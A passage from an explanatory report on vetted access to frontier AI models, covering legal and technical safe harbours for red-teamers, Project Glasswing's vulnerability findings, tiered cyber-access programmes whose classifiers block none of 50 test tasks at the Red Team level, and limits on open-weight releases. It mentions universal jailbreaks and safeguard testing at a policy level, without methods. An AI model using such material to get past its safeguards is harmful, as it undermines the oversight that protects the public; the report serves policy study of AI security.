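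| Mass-produced fake news | Both | Unknown | Probably, since distribution is the main obstacle | Evidence so far is against a large effect |

The documented harms are also the easiest to see. Most abusers need someone to look at their deepfakes, and people who adapt image models advertise their versions on public websites. Someone who gets a downloaded language model to write malware or explain a laboratory procedure leaves no such trace. The difference between documented and unmeasured harms may therefore partly reflect what outsiders can observe. A lack of recorded cases is much better evidence of safety for fake news, which has to reach an audience, than for biological weapons, which a group could prepare in secret.

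## Can vetted access keep the discovery and limit the spread?

Vetted access gives many qualified people deep access to a model and everyone else less. Few people want everyone to have a model that could help a group secretly prepare a biological weapon, but a developer that shuts everyone out loses the outsiders who might find the model's flaws. Vetted access aims to give the people who can repair a flaw more time to do so before those who would exploit it learn of it.

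Vetted access takes several forms. In a staged release, the developer starts with a small group or a weaker version and then expands access, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Researcher access programmes give approved academics free use of a model or a closer look at how it works. Governments test some models before release, usually by agreement with the developer. OpenAI, for example, gave its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and to AISI so they could study its cyber abilities and safeguards. In trusted-partner schemes, companies get a powerful model early, or with fewer safeguards, to protect their own systems or their customers'. Safe harbours often accompany these arrangements, though they can also protect people whom no developer has approved.

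### Bans, lawsuits and safe harbours

Developers' terms of service usually forbid people to make a model produce harmful material, but anyone testing its safeguards has to try to do that. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, helped show that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account used for that work without warning or explanation.

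According to the paper, fear of such bans led researchers to study milder attacks, share results only with close contacts, or work on Meta's Llama 2, which they could download and test without an account. The paper bases this on informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues. The authors acknowledged that they had not heard from people who were deterred altogether, so the problem may be larger than they knew. Most of their examples of legal threats came from ordinary computer security, although OpenAI had accused the *New York Times* of hacking its model to gather evidence for a lawsuit.

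One of the two protections Longpre and colleagues proposed is a legal safe harbour, in which a developer promises not to sue anyone who does research in good faith and follows its disclosure rules. The developer gives up claims under two US laws, one against unauthorised access to computers and one against getting round the technical locks on copyrighted work. In return, researchers report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and leave other people's data alone. Under the proposal, the developer can't be the only judge of good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic both reserved at the time. A developer cannot waive criminal law, so a researcher who tests whether an image generator will produce child abuse images may still be committing a crime.

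A technical safe harbour protects researchers' accounts from suspension. Universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse, or the developer could run a transparent appeals process and restore wrongly suspended accounts. Protecting accounts is harder to do safely than promising not to sue. Attackers who pose as researchers gain little from the legal promise, because a court would look at what they did, but much more from an account that the developer is slow to close.

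Developers have adopted little of this. After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its legal safe harbour to research on model flaws and academic safety research, though the researchers who wrote the proposal found the safe harbour's scope unclear. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers. HackerOne has since written a standard safe harbour for AI research, under which companies promise not to take legal action against researchers and to support them if someone else does. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* names no company that had adopted it. There seems to be no later count of adopters. In June 2026, *Testing the Black Box* reported that people who wanted to test health chatbots independently still had no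 reliable way to get permission.

### A head start for software makers

Project Glasswing is the largest trial of trusted-partner access so far. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, and withheld it from the public. The partners looked for flaws in software, not in AI models, so their results are only indirect evidence of whether vetted testers make models safer. But the results do show whether early access reaches people who can fix the flaws they find.

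Vetted access often preserved the discovery of flaws when partners examined their own code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. In October, Anthropic said the project had uncovered at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The company thought the true number was at least five times higher, because only some partners had answered its survey. But outsiders can't tell how many of these flaws the partners repaired. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix their own software without any entry in Anthropic's public ledger.

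The success may be due more to users owning the code than to vetting. Customers of another Anthropic service used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributed the speed largely to these companies fixing their own code.

Anthropic also searched open-source software itself and reported flaws to the maintainers, many of them volunteers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares two versions of the ledger:

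| Ledger entry | 8 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings in total | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |

VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, calls this a "staggering failure". But the ledger undercounts repairs. In an earlier VulnCheck analysis, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) noticed that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 repairs when the ledger showed 202. The figures that Lbath and colleagues collected up to November add up to 629 repairs out of 5,087 reports, or about 12%. That is still low, but it is a fairer measure than dividing repairs by all 37,966 findings, because maintainers can't be expected to fix flaws they haven't heard about.

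The backlog weakens the case for vetting because defenders lose their head start while findings await review. Maintainers had patched 18 of the published findings before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck takes the rise in duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws, although some duplicates may come from Anthropic's repeated scans. If defenders can find flaws that Anthropic has not yet reported, attackers can too.

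VulnCheck tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. The low number could mean that the early warning worked, or that most of the flaws were of little use to attackers. Maintainers rated 51% of one set of findings as critical or high in severity, while Claude rated 91.5% of them that way. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right while most of the findings are secret. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust its figures without seeing the details.

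Patch the Planet, a scheme OpenAI helped fund, tries to reduce the burden on maintainers by having security researchers check AI-generated findings and remove duplicates before passing them on. In its first week, the scheme produced 64 proposed code changes for 19 open-source projects, along with 51 other reports, according to CyberMaterial. Maintainers can test and accept a proposed change faster than they can write one, but CyberMaterial does not report how many the projects accepted.

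### How far to trust a vetted user

Both companies have also opened their cyber programmes to many more people. CyberScoop's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber program* reports that OpenAI expanded the programme to "thousands of individuals and organizations". It at first mostly covered systems that members owned or had permission to test. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI began to let approved security companies use GPT-5.5 in the products and services they sell. This brings the benefits to customers who could never pass the vetting themselves.

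Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three levels. Anthropic tested the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 with 50 simulated cyber tasks, and The Hacker News gives the results:

| Access | Work allowed | Tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | General use | 50 of 50 |
| Defense | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | 46 of 50 |
| Red Team | The above, plus authorised attacks on a client's systems | 0 of 50 |
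| Specialized | Authorised testing of safety systems, for a few organisations | Not reported |

At the Red Team level, the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards. The classifiers give no protection against these users on such tasks, so safety depends on whether Anthropic has admitted the right people, whether they keep their accounts secure, and whether anyone notices misuse. The Defense level blocks nearly everything in the test, which may be right for simulated attacks but could also hinder a defender who needs to reproduce one.

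Each additional organisation increases the chance of finding a flaw, but also the chance of a leak. If every organisation had a 0.5% chance per year of letting an attacker use its access (an invented figure), the chance of at least one failure in a year would be 22% with 50 organisations and 63% with 200. A developer can limit the damage by closing a hosted account once it discovers the problem.

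### Who gets in

Vetting tends to favour people the developer already knows. Longpre and colleagues wrote that researchers had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to join the company's programmes, while applicants without connections sometimes heard nothing. OpenAI also chooses who joins its red-teaming network and what work to commission from them. According to CyberScoop, some members work as little as five to ten hours a year.

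Rich countries also have an advantage in getting vetted access, since they have most of the large software companies and well-funded laboratories. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in June. CyberScoop reported that they were in 15 countries, so most countries probably still had none. Anthropic can reasonably begin with companies whose software is widely used, because fixing that software also protects people in countries with no members. But a hospital or bank that uses locally written software gets little of that benefit.

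A selected group may also miss flaws that its members don't think to look for. Outside researchers found that models' safeguards were weaker in languages with little training data, a problem that a team of English speakers could easily overlook. A programme that admits people by their credentials would probably have rejected the best performer on Gray Swan's original platform, who was a lawyer. Developers could reduce this problem by combining vetting with open contests, where anyone can earn deeper access by showing enough skill.

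Some flaws also appear only in ordinary use. *Testing the Black Box* notes that a chatbot's website may use the customer's history or apply extra safeguards, so researchers who reach the same model through an API may see different behaviour. A special research account can therefore be a poor substitute for permission to test the public product.

### When a government objects

Even a well-funded state laboratory such as AISI can lose its access. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The headline of Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, suggests that the decision was the companies' own, but the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director.

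Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI, saying that the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the government to widen access. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes an official who justified the policy "because they're American companies" and said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. The United States was applying the usual argument for vetting, that defenders should get a head start, to its own defenders over those of other countries.

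The dispute was short. The *Telegraph* reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The companies could again give AISI early access, though this was voluntary, as it had always been. The episode showed that AISI's access depended on the consent of the companies' government as well as the companies. AISI has a record of finding universal jailbreaks, so excluding it would remove one of the testers most likely to find serious flaws.

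Needing an invitation can also affect what testers report, since those who embarrass a developer may not be invited back. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests writing a safe harbour into the agreement between developer and evaluator, so that evaluators do not narrow their tests or soften their conclusions for fear of legal trouble. This would make agreements slower and more expensive to negotiate, and it would not help testers whom the developer refuses to admit.

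### Conditions for releasing weights

Vetting is much harder to apply to open-weight models, because a developer that has published the weights can no longer choose who uses them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose deciding before release, with stricter conditions for more dangerous models. Institutes such as AISI would work with specialists in fields like biology to set risk thresholds and testing methods. Developers would then have to show that a model was safe enough for the kind of release they wanted:

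- For most models, which fall below the thresholds, anyone could still download the weights.
- For a model above the thresholds with clear scientific value, only researchers with checked credentials could download them. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already restrict access in a similar way.
- Alongside these restricted downloads, a wider group of researchers and developers could do lower-risk experiments in a sandbox, a controlled environment in which they use a model without receiving the weights.
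- Some future models might be too dangerous for any open release.

Vetted access would preserve some of the research that open weights make possible, whether researchers download the model or use it in a sandbox, but both forms have weaknesses. A researcher with a downloaded copy can leak it, and one leak makes the model public for good. A sandbox prevents such leaks but returns control to whoever runs it, including over which experiments are allowed.

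The proposal also relied on better technical safeguards. Özcan and colleagues called TAR promising but warned that it was at an early stage. It barely helped in later tests by Hossain and colleagues. If developers had to prove that their safeguards would survive tampering, a model with dangerous abilities would have little chance of passing today. Filtering the training data is a more plausible way to pass, at least in biology.

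The largest obstacle is getting every developer to follow the same rules. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed GPT-OSS for more safety tests. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that within weeks of GPT-OSS's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without comparable evaluations. Restricting a model to vetted users protects the public only until another developer publishes an equivalent.

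### How much time does a restriction buy?

In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. By February 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the gap at less than a year. Lbath and colleagues found that within months, open-weight models could find and confirm software flaws as autonomously as earlier closed systems had.

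Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by October people were using the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro to find flaws with similar accuracy. That suggests a lead of roughly six months in cyber abilities, though similar accuracy does not show that the two models can find equally difficult flaws. Anthropic's own restriction was shorter. On 22 May it wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough for a public release of such a model, and 18 days later it released Fable 5 with new safeguards.

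Six months is long enough for a vendor to write a fix but often too short for the fix to reach everyone. Suppose defenders report a flaw on the first day of a 180-day lead. At a typical pace, the vendor takes about 110 days to repair it. Lbath and colleagues cite research in which a patch could take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines. A machine that gets the patch 180 days after its release is protected on about day 290, so it is exposed for about 110 days after the lead ends. Each week the report spends in a queue at the start adds a week of exposure.

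The same head start is more useful for flaws in a hosted model, because users don't have to install a patch. Anthropic blocked Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 in about three weeks, and OpenAI fixed the biology flaw in GPT-6.2 Astra before release. A few months of vetted testing should therefore be enough to fix most of the flaws the testers find, if a fix exists, but it would miss flaws that only a larger public would find.

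Delaying the release of open weights is useful mainly if somebody uses the time to prepare. Özcan and colleagues want stronger cyber defences for power grids and stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would make an attack harder whichever model the attacker used. These measures may take years to spread across countries and companies. A restriction of six months or a year can give them a start, but it will probably end before they are in place.
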